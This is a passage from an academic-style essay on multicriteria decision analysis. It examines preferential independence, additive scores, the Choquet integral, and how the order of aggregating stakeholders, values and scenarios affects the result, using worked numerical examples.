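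The restriction to linear rules has a similar gap. Once the scores are standardised, changes of unit don't affect a ranking by lowest score any more than a ranking by sum. In the table above, ranking by lowest score puts y first with −1.22, then x with −1.26 and z with −1.40. For a rule to respect a common interval scale, Marichal requires that multiplying every input by the same positive factor and adding the same constant change the output in the same way. The minimum and the median both meet this condition. Wolfert excludes such rules by requiring linearity, so the uniqueness of his method depends on a premise that someone who cares about the worst-off source can reject.

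An analyst can still use standardised scores safely by asking the client what one standard deviation on each source is worth and setting the weights from the answers. But these weights contain the exchange rates between the sources, and the same answers would give the same ranking on any other interval scale.

### Questions for the client

Colorni and Tsoukiàs say what the analyst needs to find out but not how to ask. The experiments suggest questions about particular changes, asked in more than one way. For the running example, an analyst might ask:

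- Where did the scores on source 1 come from? If the client would have been just as happy to write 3, 2, 1 as 70, 60, 0, the scores express only a ranking.
- On source 1, is the step from z up to y a bigger improvement than the step from y up to x? If the client can answer such questions consistently, differences on that source mean something.
- Would you give up 10 points on source 1 to gain 100 on source 2? What about 20, or 5? The analyst should describe what the points stand for, such as euros or decibels, since nobody has preferences about points as such.
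- If the list also contained an alternative much worse on source 2 than x, would your last answer change? It shouldn't, although the weight on the full range of source 2 should rise.
- How much is source 2 worth as a whole, and how much are its parts worth separately? If the parts add up to much more than the whole, the analyst should go back to trade-offs between actual levels.
- Is source 1 as badly off under z as source 2 is under x? A client who can answer this but not the questions about trade-offs can compare levels without comparing differences.
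- If the sources are people, who should decide how their gains compare, and would the others accept that person's judgement? If they are scenarios, would the same improvement be worth as much to you in each of them?

The client may not need to answer precisely. If the scores on sources 1 and 3 are already in a common unit, x leads y by 15 points on them together. To choose between x and y by adding, the analyst only needs to know whether moving from x's level to y's level on source 2 is worth more than 15 points. If the client can't say whether it is worth 40 or 150, y still has the higher total either way.

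## Does one source's preference depend on the levels of the others?

Thierry said how much acceleration was worth €1,000 to him when comparing two cars with the same brakes. The analyst can ignore the brakes only if Thierry would have given the same answer for two cars with worse ones. If he would pay less for acceleration in a car with worse brakes, the exchange rate between cost and acceleration depends on the brakes, and no single scale for acceleration is right for every car.

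Preferential independence excludes such cases. It requires that when two alternatives have the same level on some of the sources, their order stays the same if that shared level changes for both. Adding the sources' scores depends on this condition, because the score for a shared level appears in both totals and cancels out, whatever the level is.

Bouyssou and colleagues distinguish weak independence from strong independence. Under weak independence, the preference between alternatives that differ on only one source doesn't depend on the levels they share on the others. Price is weakly independent, for example, if a cheaper car is always better than an otherwise identical but more expensive one. Strong independence, which additive scores need, extends this to alternatives that differ on any group of sources, so trade-offs within the group also can't depend on the levels of the other sources.

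The strong form fails for the client who preferred y to x but q to p, and whose statements no additive function could fit. This client prefers scores of 60 and 100 on the first two sources to scores of 70 and 0 when source 3 is at 60 or a little more, but has the opposite preference when source 3 is at 40.

An analyst with eleven sources would have 2,046 groups to test. Bouyssou and Pirlot note that testing all of them is unnecessary if the levels are varied enough. By a theorem that the economist W. M. Gorman published in 1968, the analyst then needs to test only the ten pairs that contain one chosen source, such as cost with size and cost with noise.

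### When additive scores exist

Independence is necessary for adding, and with three or more sources it is nearly sufficient. The economist Gérard Debreu proved this in 1960 for preferences that vary continuously. In 1964 Duncan Luce and John Tukey reached a similar result for two sources by building standard sequences, and other researchers soon extended their method to more. In the version that Bouyssou and Pirlot give, the client has a weak order over all combinations of levels, and three conditions hold:

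- At least three sources matter, in the sense that a change on that source alone can make an alternative better or worse.
- The levels are finely graded. If one level on a source makes an alternative better than some target and another makes it worse, a level in between makes it exactly as good.
- No difference is infinitely large compared with another, so a standard sequence that stays between two levels has a finite number of steps.

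Under these conditions, additive scores exist if and only if preferences are strongly independent. The scores then have a common unit, and each source has its own arbitrary zero.

Two sources need one more condition. Suppose a client ranks alternatives by the higher of their two scores plus twice the lower. A higher score on either source always helps, so preferences are independent. The client is indifferent between (0, 3) and (1, 1), which both come to 3, and between (1, 5) and (2, 3), which both come to 7. If additive scores v₁ and v₂ existed, then

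v₁(0) + v₂(3) = v₁(1) + v₂(1), and

v₁(1) + v₂(5) = v₁(2) + v₂(3).

Adding the two equations and cancelling the common terms gives v₁(0) + v₂(5) = v₁(2) + v₂(1), so the client should be indifferent between (0, 5) and (2, 1). But the client's rule assigns these options values of 5 and 4, so no additive scores fit. The Thomsen condition rules out such cases by requiring the third indifference whenever the first two hold.

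With two sources, fixing one leaves only the other to vary, so independence means that the ranking of each source's levels does not depend on the level of the other. With three, fixing one leaves two to vary, and independence also requires that the trade-off between those two not depend on the level of the third. This much stronger requirement makes the Thomsen condition unnecessary, but the levels must still be finely graded. Gonzales gives an example in which only two sources have finely graded levels and independence does not imply the Thomsen condition.

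### Marks in three subjects

An admissions committee compares students by their marks out of 20:

| | Mathematics | Physics | Literature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clara | 16 | 11 | 9 |
| David | 16 | 13 | 7 |
| Emma | 6 | 13 | 7 |
| Felix | 6 | 11 | 9 |

The committee prefers Clara to David because she is better at literature, and both are so good at mathematics that David's two extra marks in physics add little. It also prefers Emma to Felix because she is better at physics. Both are weak at mathematics, so the committee looks to physics for evidence that they can cope with science.

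Let m, p and l be additive scores for the three subjects. The preference for Clara over David means that

m(16) + p(11) + l(9) > m(16) + p(13) + l(7).

Subtracting m(16) from both sides leaves p(11) + l(9) > p(13) + l(7). The preference for Emma over Felix means that

m(6) + p(13) + l(7) > m(6) + p(11) + l(9),

and subtracting m(6) leaves p(13) + l(7) > p(11) + l(9), which contradicts the previous result. The functions m, p and l could have any shape, so no weights or scales can remove the contradiction.

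The committee may still prefer a higher mark to a lower one in every subject when the other marks are equal. If so, its preferences satisfy weak independence but violate strong independence.

### The Choquet integral

One way to model the committee's preferences is to give weights to groups of subjects as well as to single subjects. Grabisch and Labreuche (2010), in *A decade of application of the Choquet and Sugeno integrals*, explain how to do this with a capacity μ, which assigns a number to every group of sources. The empty group gets 0, the full group gets 1, and adding a source to a group never lowers its number. The capacity of a group is the overall score, from 0 to 1, of an alternative that is fully satisfactory on the sources in the group and unacceptable on the rest. For the committee, let the capacities be:

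| Group | Capacity |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.45 |
| Physics | 0.45 |
| Literature | 0.30 |
| Mathematics and physics | 0.50 |
| Physics and literature | 0.80 |
| Mathematics and literature | 0.90 |
| All three | 1 |

The Choquet integral sorts a student's marks from lowest to highest. It counts the lowest mark in full, since the student has reached at least that level in all three subjects. It then multiplies the rise to the middle mark by the capacity of the two subjects that reach it, and the rise to the highest mark by the capacity of the one subject that reaches that. For three sources with scores a ≤ b ≤ c,

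C = a + (b − a) × μ(the two sources with scores b and c) + (c − b) × μ(the source with score c).

The results agree with both of the committee's preferences:

| | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clara | 9 + 2 × 0.50 + 5 × 0.45 | 12.25 |
| David | 7 + 6 × 0.50 + 3 × 0.45 | 11.35 |
| Emma | 6 + 1 × 0.80 + 6 × 0.45 | 9.5 |
| Felix | 6 + 3 × 0.80 + 2 × 0.45 | 9.3 |

The integral is a weighted average whose weights depend on the order of the marks. For Clara and David, whose best subject is mathematics and whose worst is literature, the weights are 0.45 for mathematics, 0.05 for physics and 0.50 for literature, so a point in literature is worth ten points in physics. For Emma and Felix, whose best subject is physics and whose worst is mathematics, the weights are 0.20 for mathematics, 0.45 for physics and 0.35 for literature, so a point in physics is worth more than a point in literature.

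Mathematics and physics have capacities of 0.45 each but only 0.50 together, because they partly provide the same evidence. *On the Extension of Pseudo-Boolean Functions for the Aggregation of Interacting Criteria* (2008) calls this negative interaction. Mathematics and literature interact positively, since their joint capacity of 0.90 is more than the sum of their separate capacities, 0.45 and 0.30. A single subject's capacity can therefore be a poor guide to its importance. The Shapley value is a better guide, and it averages what a subject adds to the group over every order in which the subjects could join. It is 0.325 for mathematics, 0.275 for physics and 0.40 for literature, so literature is the most important overall, although it has the lowest capacity on its own.

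If the sources don't interact, the capacity of a group is the sum of its members' capacities, and the integral becomes an ordinary weighted average. Allowing for interactions takes six numbers for three sources and 2,046 for eleven, although Grabisch and Labreuche describe simpler versions that need fewer. The analyst also has to compare levels across sources to sort them. This is reasonable for marks out of 20, but for cost and noise the client must first say which level of each is unacceptable and which is satisfactory. Because the sources interact, the analyst has to build each source's scale by asking about complete alternatives in which every other source is at its unacceptable level.

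Even so, a capacity cannot represent every preference. If the committee preferred Clara to David but reversed its view once both had 14 in mathematics, mathematics would still be their best subject and the weights would not change, so no capacity would work with these marks. *As simple as possible but not simpler in Multiple Criteria Decision Aiding* (2019) describes a dean for whom physics matters more than mathematics when marks are above 25 and less when they are below. The paper lets the capacity vary with the level of the marks. Each such extension can represent more preferences, but it also makes a client's mistakes harder for the analyst to notice.

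### The same condition across scenarios

When the sources are scenarios, independence becomes the sure-thing principle, which the statistician Leonard Savage made part of his theory of rational choice in 1954. If two options have the same result in some scenario, that result should not affect the choice between them. The economist Maurice Allais had already devised choices in which many people violate this principle. In a common version, a lottery has 100 tickets, and the prizes are in millions of euros:

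| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2 to 11 | Tickets 12 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Option B | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Option C | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Option D | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Many people choose A over B, because they don't want to risk losing a certain million. They also choose D over C, because ten winning tickets are nearly as good as eleven and the prize is five times as large. But A pays the same as C on the first eleven tickets, and B pays the same as D. On the remaining tickets, A pays the same as B, and C pays the same as D. These tickets correspond to mathematics in the example of the four students, and the same subtraction shows that no additive scores fit these choices. Savage at first made both choices too, but after arranging the options in a table like this one, he decided that his second choice had been a mistake.

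Others concluded that the principle was at fault. According to *Conjoint axiomatization of the Choquet integral for heterogeneous product sets* (2016), models whose weights depend on the order of the results first appeared in decision theory as a response to criticism of Savage's axioms. David Schmeidler's version replaces probabilities with a capacity. Let 5 million have a utility of 1 and 1 million a utility of 0.8, and let the capacities of 10, 11 and 99 tickets be 0.10, 0.11 and 0.90. Then A is worth 0.8 and B 0.74, while D is worth 0.10 and C 0.088, so A ranks above B and D above C, as in the common choices. These capacities differ from the real probabilities only for 99 tickets, which count for 0.90 instead of 0.99, and this gives certainty extra value.

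### The same condition across people

When the sources are people, independence means that anyone whose welfare is the same under two policies should not influence the choice between them. This is the separability condition that helped to single out leximin when only levels of welfare are comparable. Without it, a council choosing a bus route might need to know how well off the ancient Egyptians were. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought it absurd for present decisions to depend on Egyptology in this way.

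People who care about equality have a reason to reject the condition. Suppose a policy can leave Ann and Ben at 50 each or put Ann at 80 and Ben at 30, and does not affect Carl and Dana. Let the group use a rule that takes the average and subtracts half the gap between the average and the lowest score:

| | Ann | Ben | Carl | Dana | Group score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment, others equal | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
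| Unequal treatment, others equal | 80 | 30 | 50 | 50 | 41.25 |
| Equal treatment, others unequal | 50 | 50 | 80 | 30 | 41.25 |
| Unequal treatment, others unequal | 80 | 30 | 80 | 30 | 42.5 |

If Carl and Dana are both at 50, equal treatment makes everyone equal, so the rule favours it. If they are at 80 and 30, someone is at 30 either way, so the rule favours the option with the larger total.

This objection arises only for those who think that inequality is bad because of how people's positions compare. One can also favor the badly off by counting a gain for more when it goes to somebody at a low level, for instance by adding the square roots of people's welfare. The value of a person's gain then depends only on that person's own level, so independence holds. The special cases of the additive model that Bouyssou and Pirlot list include inequality measures of the kind that Anthony Atkinson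 and Amartya Sen studied.

In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome treats people, times and possible states of the world as places where good can occur. Adding good across any of these dimensions requires the same kind of independence, and he defends it against both objections by describing the results more fully. Somebody who draws ticket 1 after choosing B has missed out on a guaranteed million and may be bitterly disappointed. Somebody who draws it after choosing D has no comparable loss, so the two zeros in the table may be different results. Likewise, if inequality is unfair to Ben, that unfairness harms him and should lower his score when others have more than he does.

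If results are described so finely that each is unique to the option that produces it, two options never share a result and any pattern of choices satisfies the condition. To avoid this, Broome distinguishes results only when they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The analyst must then judge which differences matter before applying the condition. In Diamond's example, where a coin toss gives Ben a fair chance, the relevant difference involves both people and scenarios, so the analyst can't deal with either separately.

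### Conditional preferences without numbers

Clients often find it easier to state a conditional preference than to supply a capacity. A diner can say "red wine with meat, white wine with fish" without knowing how much the right wine is worth. *CP-nets* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2011) represents such statements as a network. Each feature of the alternatives is a node, and an arrow runs from one feature to another if the preference on the second depends on the first. The client ranks the levels of each feature, all else being equal, for every combination of levels of the features that point to it.

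Suppose the diner prefers meat to fish with either wine. The network has one arrow, from the main course to the wine, and three statements: meat over fish, red over white with meat, and white over red with fish. Changing one feature at a time gives this ranking:

1. Meat with red wine
2. Meat with white wine
3. Fish with white wine
4. Fish with red wine

A single statement places each meal above the next, so the diner has ranked all four without giving a number. But if the menu also offers cake or fruit, and the diner always prefers cake, the network does not rank meat, red wine and fruit against meat, white wine and cake. The first meal has the better wine and the second has the better dessert, and the diner has not said whether wine or dessert matters more.

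*Reasoning about soft constraints and conditional preferences* (2009) reports that finding the best alternative is fast if the arrows do not form a loop. The computer starts with the features that depend on nothing else, picks their best levels and follows the arrows. Deciding whether one alternative is better than another is NP-hard even without loops, though some special cases are easy. The method is therefore better suited to a client who can assemble an alternative from its parts than to one who must choose from a short list.

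It also captures less of the admissions committee's preference than of the diner's. The committee prefers higher marks in every subject whatever the other marks are, so its network has no arrows, and the statements do not rank Clara against David. To record the committee's view, the analyst would have to merge physics and literature into one feature, draw an arrow to it from mathematics, and ask the committee to rank pairs of marks for each level of mathematics.

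### What stakeholders accept in practice

Reichert, Niederberger and colleagues (2019) observe in *The need for unconventional value aggregation techniques* that most applications still use addition, despite a large literature on alternatives. They suggest that analysts like addition because it is simple and requires few questions.

Some researchers have recently asked stakeholders whether they accept what adding implies. Bergup, Finke and colleagues (2026), in *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives*, studied how Ruhr University Bochum, a large German university, could supply its campus with energy without greenhouse gas emissions by 2045. They interviewed stakeholders and identified eleven objectives, including investment cost, land use and exposure to energy prices. They then used an optimisation model to generate 691 feasible systems, all within 30 per cent of the lowest possible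 cost. In a second round, twelve people from groups such as students, staff and management gave swing weights and answered bisection questions. Two shared responsibility for decisions and answered jointly, so the twelve people are counted as eleven stakeholders.

Bergup and colleagues then showed each stakeholder hypothetical energy systems that performed well on different objectives, and asked when the systems would be equally good overall. With equal weights, for example, a system that scores 1 on cost and 0 on security of supply has the same weighted total as one that scores 0.5 on both. A stakeholder who prefers the second system rejects the implication that the two are equally good. The stakeholders "largely rejected" such implications and were reluctant to let a good result on one objective make up for a bad one on another.

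To represent this reluctance, Bergup and colleagues used a weighted power mean:

V(a) = (w₁v₁(a)^γ + w₂v₂(a)^γ + … + wₙvₙ(a)^γ)^(1/γ)

The scores v run from 0 to 1 and the weights w add up to 1. When the exponent γ is 1, the formula gives the ordinary weighted average. As γ falls, low scores pull the result down more. At γ = 0, the formula is replaced by the product of the scores, each raised to the power of its weight, so a single score of 0 makes the result 0. Bergup and colleagues set a baseline of γ = 0.2 from the stakeholders' answers. They describe this value as a rough approximation and vary it in a sensitivity analysis.

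An exponent of 0.2 is a large departure from adding. The system that scores 1 and 0 is now worth only as much as one that scores about 0.03 on both objectives. In the running example, with equal weights and scores out of 100, the results are:

| | Ordinary average | Power mean with γ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| x | 45 | 8.9 |
| y | 73.3 | 71.6 |
| z | 41.7 | 8.2 |

The ranking is the same, but x and z lose most of their value because each has a score of 0.

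Bergup and colleagues present their questions as a simplified test of preferential independence. But the power mean satisfies independence whenever γ is above 0. Raising the result to the power γ does not change the ranking, and it leaves a plain sum of the terms wv^γ, in which shared levels cancel. Marichal makes the same point about a wider family of averages that includes this one. The stakeholders' answers therefore show that one can't add the scores from the bisection questions directly, but not that the preference on one objective depends on the levels of the others. An analyst could still add the scores after raising each to the power 0.2.

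Grabisch and Labreuche's introductory example for the Choquet integral has the same limitation. Their client prefers an alternative with scores (0.4, 0.4) to one with scores (1, 0), and is indifferent between (1, 0) and (0, 1). No weighted sum of these scores fits, because the indifference requires equal weights and 0.8 is less than 1. Adding the square roots of the scores does fit, since the total is about 1.26 for (0.4, 0.4) and 1 for the other two. A dislike of unbalanced alternatives may therefore only require rescaling the scores, but no rescaling would make a weighted sum fit the committee's preferences among the four students.

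A fixed formula such as the power mean can still be wrong for a particular client. In *Identifying non-additive multi-attribute value functions based on uncertain indifference statements*, Haag, Lienert and colleagues (2019) developed a method that can identify a value function of any shape, without assuming a formula. The analyst asks trade-off questions and infers the function from the answers, treating them as uncertain.

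### Choosing the values again

Bouyssou and colleagues report that many authors, including Ralph Keeney and Bernard Roy, blame violations of independence almost entirely on badly chosen values. Someone who prefers pizza to steak today may prefer steak tomorrow if they eat pizza today. Their preference for tomorrow's meal then depends on today's, but adding variety as a value explains this dependence. Similarly, an analyst can replace separate ratings of the wine and the main course with a rating of how well they go together.

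The committee's preferences may have a similar explanation. Suppose it cares about scientific ability, judged by the better of the mathematics and physics marks, and about literature. If scientific ability has a weight of 0.6 and literature 0.4, Clara scores 13.2 and David 12.4, while Emma scores 10.6 and Felix 10.2. A weighted sum of these two values reproduces the committee's preferences, which no additive scores for the three subjects could fit.

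The analyst can check this explanation by asking the committee to compare Clara, who has 16, 11 and 9, with a student who has 16, 15 and 9. If only the better science mark matters, the two are equally good. Under the Choquet integral, the other student scores slightly higher, with 12.45 against 12.25. If the committee prefers the student with the higher physics mark, it does not judge science by the better mark alone, and the analyst has to revise the new value or return to the original three.

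Marichal warns that analysts who need independent values tend to construct them or assume that their existing values are independent, which biases the evaluation. A new value is useful only if the client can assess it without first deciding which alternative is better overall. Variety meets this condition because one can count how often a dish is repeated, but "suitability for the course" does not, because the committee would have to rank the students before it could rate them.

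When a client reverses a preference, the analyst should ask why before changing the model. If the reason is something missing from the list, the analyst can add it, and if two values partly measure the same thing, merge them. If the client still prefers Clara to David and Emma to Felix after seeing the subtraction, and no better list of values explains why, the dependence is real. The analyst can then use a Choquet integral, or build one additive model for students who are strong in mathematics and another for those who are weak. Separate models are easier to explain, but the committee must also say how students compare across the two groups.

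## Are stakeholders, values and scenarios one problem, and does the order of combining them matter?

Colorni and Tsoukiàs hold that an analyst faces the same technical problem whether the relations come from stakeholders, values or scenarios. If they are right, a rule that suits one kind of source should at least be available for the others. Their example of Alice, who is deciding whether to submit a paper to a selective conference and when to buy an air ticket, is a good test. The sources are scenarios, and each gives a plain ranking of her options. Buying now ranks first in both scenarios where the organisers accept her paper, and last if they reject it. Waiting ranks above not submitting only if they accept it and the later fare is affordable.

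### Counting scenarios as if they were voters

If the three scenarios were voters, majority comparison would put buying now first, because it beats both waiting and not submitting by two to one. Colorni and Tsoukiàs instead conclude that if the conference accepts few papers and Alice dislikes risk, the rational decision is not to submit. They let one scenario outweigh the other two because it is much more likely.

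The result of counting scenarios equally also depends on how the analyst divides up the future. Suppose the analyst splits rejection into rejection with helpful reviews and rejection without them, and Alice's ranking is the same in both. There are now four scenarios, and buying now only ties with not submitting. If the analyst splits rejection into three scenarios, not submitting wins by three to two, although Alice's chances haven't changed. A committee's size doesn't depend on the analyst, and counting its members equally is a matter of fairness, but counting scenarios equally amounts to assuming that they are equally likely.

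Defenders of the claim can reply that likelihood is a kind of weight. Colorni and Tsoukiàs group the likelihood of a scenario with the relative importance of a value, because an analyst can infer both from simpler preferences. If Alice would rather stake a prize on rejection than on acceptance, she considers rejection more likely, and the analyst can let it outweigh the two acceptance scenarios together. With probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1 for the acceptance scenarios and 0.7 for rejection, a weighted majority ranks not submitting first, waiting second and buying now last. The analyst is still building one relation from three, so the claim still holds for the form of the task.

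But a weighted majority lets any scenario with a probability above one half decide every comparison alone, however much is at stake in the other scenarios. With the utilities Alice gave earlier, waiting is 5 points worse than not submitting if the organisers reject her paper, 10 points worse if they accept it and the fare is too high, and 50 points better if they accept it and the fare is affordable. Waiting therefore has the higher expected utility, by 45.5 to 40, although it loses the weighted vote by 0.8 to 0.2. An analyst who knows the likelihoods therefore still has to ask about differences of preference.

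Colorni and Tsoukiàs also argue that their approach helps in the search for new alternatives. None of Alice's options does well in all three rankings, so they add a fourth, in which she pays a small fee to reserve a ticket at today's price and waits for the organisers' decision. They rank it second in every scenario, though its place under rejection is open to doubt, since waiting without a reservation leads to the same rejection and saves the fee. Suppose the reservation has a utility of 95 for Alice if the organisers accept her paper and 30 if they don't. With a two-in-three chance of an affordable fare after acceptance, it then has the highest expected utility of the four options whenever her chance of acceptance is between about 17 and 86 per cent. A mediator does the same thing when looking for a proposal that every stakeholder ranks second, so seeing the two problems as one has a practical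 benefit.

### Combining by rows or by columns

Many problems involve two kinds of source at once, and the analyst then has to decide which to combine first. In the accepted version of their paper, Colorni and Tsoukiàs remark in passing that the path is not always neutral. The working paper that Colorni and Tsoukiàs had circulated earlier in 2023 lacks the remark, and neither version gives an example. A small one is enough. Three stakeholders compare sites a and b on three values, and each cell of the table names the site that the stakeholder prefers on that value:

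| | Cost | Safety | Noise | Majority across values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stakeholder 1 | a | a | b | a |
| Stakeholder 2 | a | b | a | a |
| Stakeholder 3 | b | b | b | b |
| Majority across stakeholders | a | b | b | |

If each stakeholder first reaches an overall view, a wins by two stakeholders to one. If the stakeholders first vote on each value, b wins by two values to one. Counting all nine cells at once also favours b, by five to four.

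Every step here is a majority vote between two alternatives, the case where majority comparison is best justified. However, each step discards the margin of the vote. Stakeholder 3 prefers b on all three values, but after the first step this counts for no more than stakeholder 1's preference for a on two values out of three.

Political scientists call this the Ostrogorski paradox. *Two-stage discrete aggregation* starts from Hans Daudt and Douglas Rae's 1976 example of it. Five equally large groups of voters face three issues and two parties, Red and Black, which disagree on every issue. Three of the groups each agree with Red on two issues, a different pair for each group, and the other two groups agree with Black on everything. If people vote for the party they agree with on more issues, Red wins by three groups to two. Yet on every issue, three of the five groups side with Black. *Two-stage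 discrete aggregation* extends the analysis from majority votes on yes-or-no questions to two-stage procedures in general, with any finite number of ordered levels in place of yes or no.

The two routes can diverge from the overall count only to a limited extent. To win a two-stage majority vote in which nobody is indifferent, an alternative needs more than half of the rows and more than half of the cells in each of those rows, and so more than a quarter of all the cells. In a table with five rows and five columns, nine of the 25 cells can be enough. An alternative that holds at least three quarters of the cells therefore wins whichever order the analyst uses.

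Adding scores avoids the paradox because a table of numbers has the same total whether one adds the rows or the columns first. But this is true only if the weights are the same throughout. If each stakeholder has their own weights, the order can matter for sums too.

### Unanimity that rests on different beliefs

Suppose Ann and Ben are considering a change that would affect them as follows, in points that are comparable between them:

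| | s | t |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | +10 | −12 |
| Ben | −12 | +10 |
| Total | −2 | −2 |

First, let s and t be two scenarios. Ann gives s a probability of 0.8, and Ben gives t a probability of 0.8. Ann and Ben each expect to gain 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 12 = 5.6 points. If the analyst first combines the scenarios for each person, both favour the change. If the analyst first combines the people within each scenario, the change loses 2 points in each scenario, so the group should reject it.

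Suppose Ann and Ben bet on different horses in a race. The loser pays 12, the winner receives 10 and the bookmaker keeps 2. Both want to bet only because they disagree about which horse is likely to win. The economist and philosopher Philippe Mongin called such agreement spurious unanimity, meaning that people want the same thing for reasons that contradict one another.

Let s and t be two values, low rent and quiet, and let the change be a swap of flats. Ann gets a cheaper, noisier flat and Ben a quieter, more expensive one. Ann gives rent a weight of 0.8, and Ben gives quiet a weight of 0.8. The numbers are the same as before, so each gains 5.6 points overall, and the total for each value is again −2. But nothing is wrong with this agreement, because neither Ann nor Ben is mistaken about anything and the swap leaves both better off by their own standards.

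This is a serious difficulty for anyone who takes the claim that there is one problem to mean that one method will do. The two tables and their weights are identical, yet a sensible analyst would approve the swap and hesitate over the bet, because a probability is a belief that evidence may show to be wrong, whereas the weight on quiet is a priority that Ben is entitled to. Colorni and Tsoukiàs can still say that the problem has the same form, but the analyst can't tell from the form whether to respect the agreement.

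The difficulty goes beyond this one example. In 1979 Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser studied groups that derive their probabilities from the members' probabilities alone and their utilities from the members' utilities alone, then maximise expected utility. They proved that no such procedure can respect every unanimous preference unless one member's probabilities always prevail. Mongin proved a related result in 1995. *Collective decisions under uncertainty* (2025) summarises it as showing that if people disagree in both tastes and beliefs, a planner who maximises expected utility and obeys the Pareto principle must let one person dictate. Harsanyi's theorem, which supports adding people's utilities, avoids this only because it assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities.

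The example of Ann and Ben shows why. Suppose the group gives s a probability of p and gives the two people weights of w₁ and w₂. A point for Ann is worth p × w₁ to the group in s and (1 − p) × w₁ in t. Ann considers a point in s worth four points in t. For the group to follow her preferences whenever Ben is indifferent, p has to be 0.8, unless w₁ is zero. By the same reasoning for Ben, p has to be 0.2, unless w₂ is zero. Since p cannot be both, one of the two people must have no weight.

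Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler proposed a remedy in 2004. They require the group to follow a unanimous preference only when the results depend on events to which everyone assigns the same probability, such as the toss of a coin they all consider fair. Under this weaker condition, the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities, and its probabilities are a weighted average of their probabilities. In Ann and Ben's case, the group rejects the change whichever average it uses, because the change loses 2 points in both scenarios.

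With this remedy, however, a group may refuse what all its members want because of a probability that none of them holds. That seems reasonable for a public project, where others will bear part of the loss, but more intrusive for a private bet between adults. Averaging also gives no extra weight to the person who knows more. If Ann has watched both horses train and Ben has not, the analyst would do better to have them share what they know before averaging.

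### Fair chances and fair results

The order can matter even when everybody agrees about the probabilities. In Diamond's example, a coin toss decides whether Ann or Ben, who have equal claims, gets an indivisible good. There are two ways to evaluate the toss. In an ex post approach, one judges how equal the results are in each scenario and then averages over scenarios. In an ex ante approach, one works out each person's expected result and then judges how equal those are. *Decision Making Under Multidimensional Risk* (Ke and Zhang, 2026) uses a similar case to compare the two approaches.

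Suppose the group judges any distribution by the score of the worst-off person. The table adds a third policy, which gives both people the good if a fair coin lands heads and neither if it lands tails:

| Policy | Heads (Ann, Ben) | Tails (Ann, Ben) | People first, then scenarios | Scenarios first, then people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give it to Ann | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Toss for it | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
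| Both or neither | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Only the last column reflects Diamond's view that the toss is better than giving the good to Ann. Broome compared the toss with a policy like the third. Both give each person an even chance, but the toss is certain to leave one with less than the other. Someone who objects to that inequality will prefer the third policy, and only the column that combines people first reflects this preference.

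A group may well want to respect both judgements. Ke and Zhang's model allows mixtures of the two approaches. It arranges the dimensions of a decision in a tree, so that the analyst evaluates some jointly, some separately, and some conditionally on how others turn out. For instance, a government could care about equal results among the people within each village but only about equal chances between villages. The model can represent this by treating each village as a group and evaluating its members jointly. But the analyst then has to justify the grouping as well as the scores.

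### When the order makes no difference

Economists have worked out exactly when an analyst can ignore the order. Mongin and Pivato (2015), in *Ranking multidimensional alternatives and uncertain prospects*, represent each alternative as a table of numbers with at least two rows and two columns. They assume that the overall relation is a weak order and impose four conditions:

- Continuity: very small changes in the numbers do not abruptly reverse a strict preference.
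- Monotonicity: raising the number in any one cell makes the alternative better.
- Row preferences: each row has its own ranking, and if two alternatives differ only in that row, the one with the better row is better overall.
- Column preferences: the same holds for each column.

If the numbers can vary freely enough, these conditions imply that each cell has its own scoring function, and that one alternative is better overall than another when its cells' scores have a higher total.

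The conclusion is surprisingly strong given how mild the row and column conditions look. Suppose the rows are people and the columns are two scenarios, heads and tails on a coin toss. The row condition says that if a change affects only Ann's prospects, the group follows Ann's preference. Under the column condition, if two policies differ only in what happens after heads, the group can compare them without considering what happens after tails.

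The proof depends on the overlap between rows and columns. The row condition makes preferences over the first row independent of the other cells, and the column condition does the same for the first column. The first row and first column share a corner cell. Gorman's theorem implies that when two independent groups of cells overlap, the cells they share are also independent of the rest, and so are all their cells taken together. Applying this repeatedly extends independence to every group of cells. This is strong preferential independence, and Debreu's theorem then yields additive scores. Li, Rohde and Wakker (2026), in *The Deceptive Beauty of Monotonicity, and the Million-Dollar Question*, trace the idea back to André Nataf, who asked in 1948 when aggregating production inputs firm by firm gives the same result as aggregating them input by input.

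An analyst who combines the cells within each row first, and then combines the row results, satisfies the row condition, because a row can affect the outcome only through its own result. An analyst who starts with the columns satisfies the column condition. If both orders always give the same ranking, that ranking satisfies both conditions and, under these assumptions, must be additive. Conversely, an additive rule gives the same ranking in either order. Anyone who wants to allow for interactions, such as a dislike of inequality or of unbalanced results, therefore has to choose an order and justify it.

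Li and colleagues stress that this is easy to miss. In their example, a manager compares payments at two dates in two equally likely scenarios, s and t. She adds up the payments in each scenario and, being cautious, gives extra weight to the lower total. Suppose the second payment will be 2 in t and nothing in s, and she can choose in which scenario to receive a first payment of 1. She chooses s, since she prefers totals of 1 and 2 to totals of 0 and 3. If the second payment will instead be 2 in s and nothing in t, she chooses t. She meant only to be cautious about risk, but her preference about the first payment depends on the second.

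The same would happen if the two dates were two values, such as cost and safety. If an analyst finds that a client's preferences on cost depend on safety, the cause may therefore be the client's caution about scenarios rather than any connection between cost and safety. The analyst can check by repeating the question with results that are certain. If the dependence disappears, the analyst should keep the additive scores within each scenario and model the caution separately.

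The theorem is even more restrictive for people and scenarios. Mongin and Pivato add the assumption that the group ranks results in the same way in every scenario. The group and all its members must then maximise expected utility with the same probabilities, although none of the conditions refers to probability. This result rules out reconciling the two routes by weakening the sure-thing principle, as many economists had hoped to do. According to Mongin and Pivato, Broome treats agreement on probabilities as a severe restriction that people could still meet, while Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont regard it as closer to an impossibility. People who have seen the same evidence may well agree on probabilities, but there is little reason to expect agreement if probabilities are purely personal starting points.

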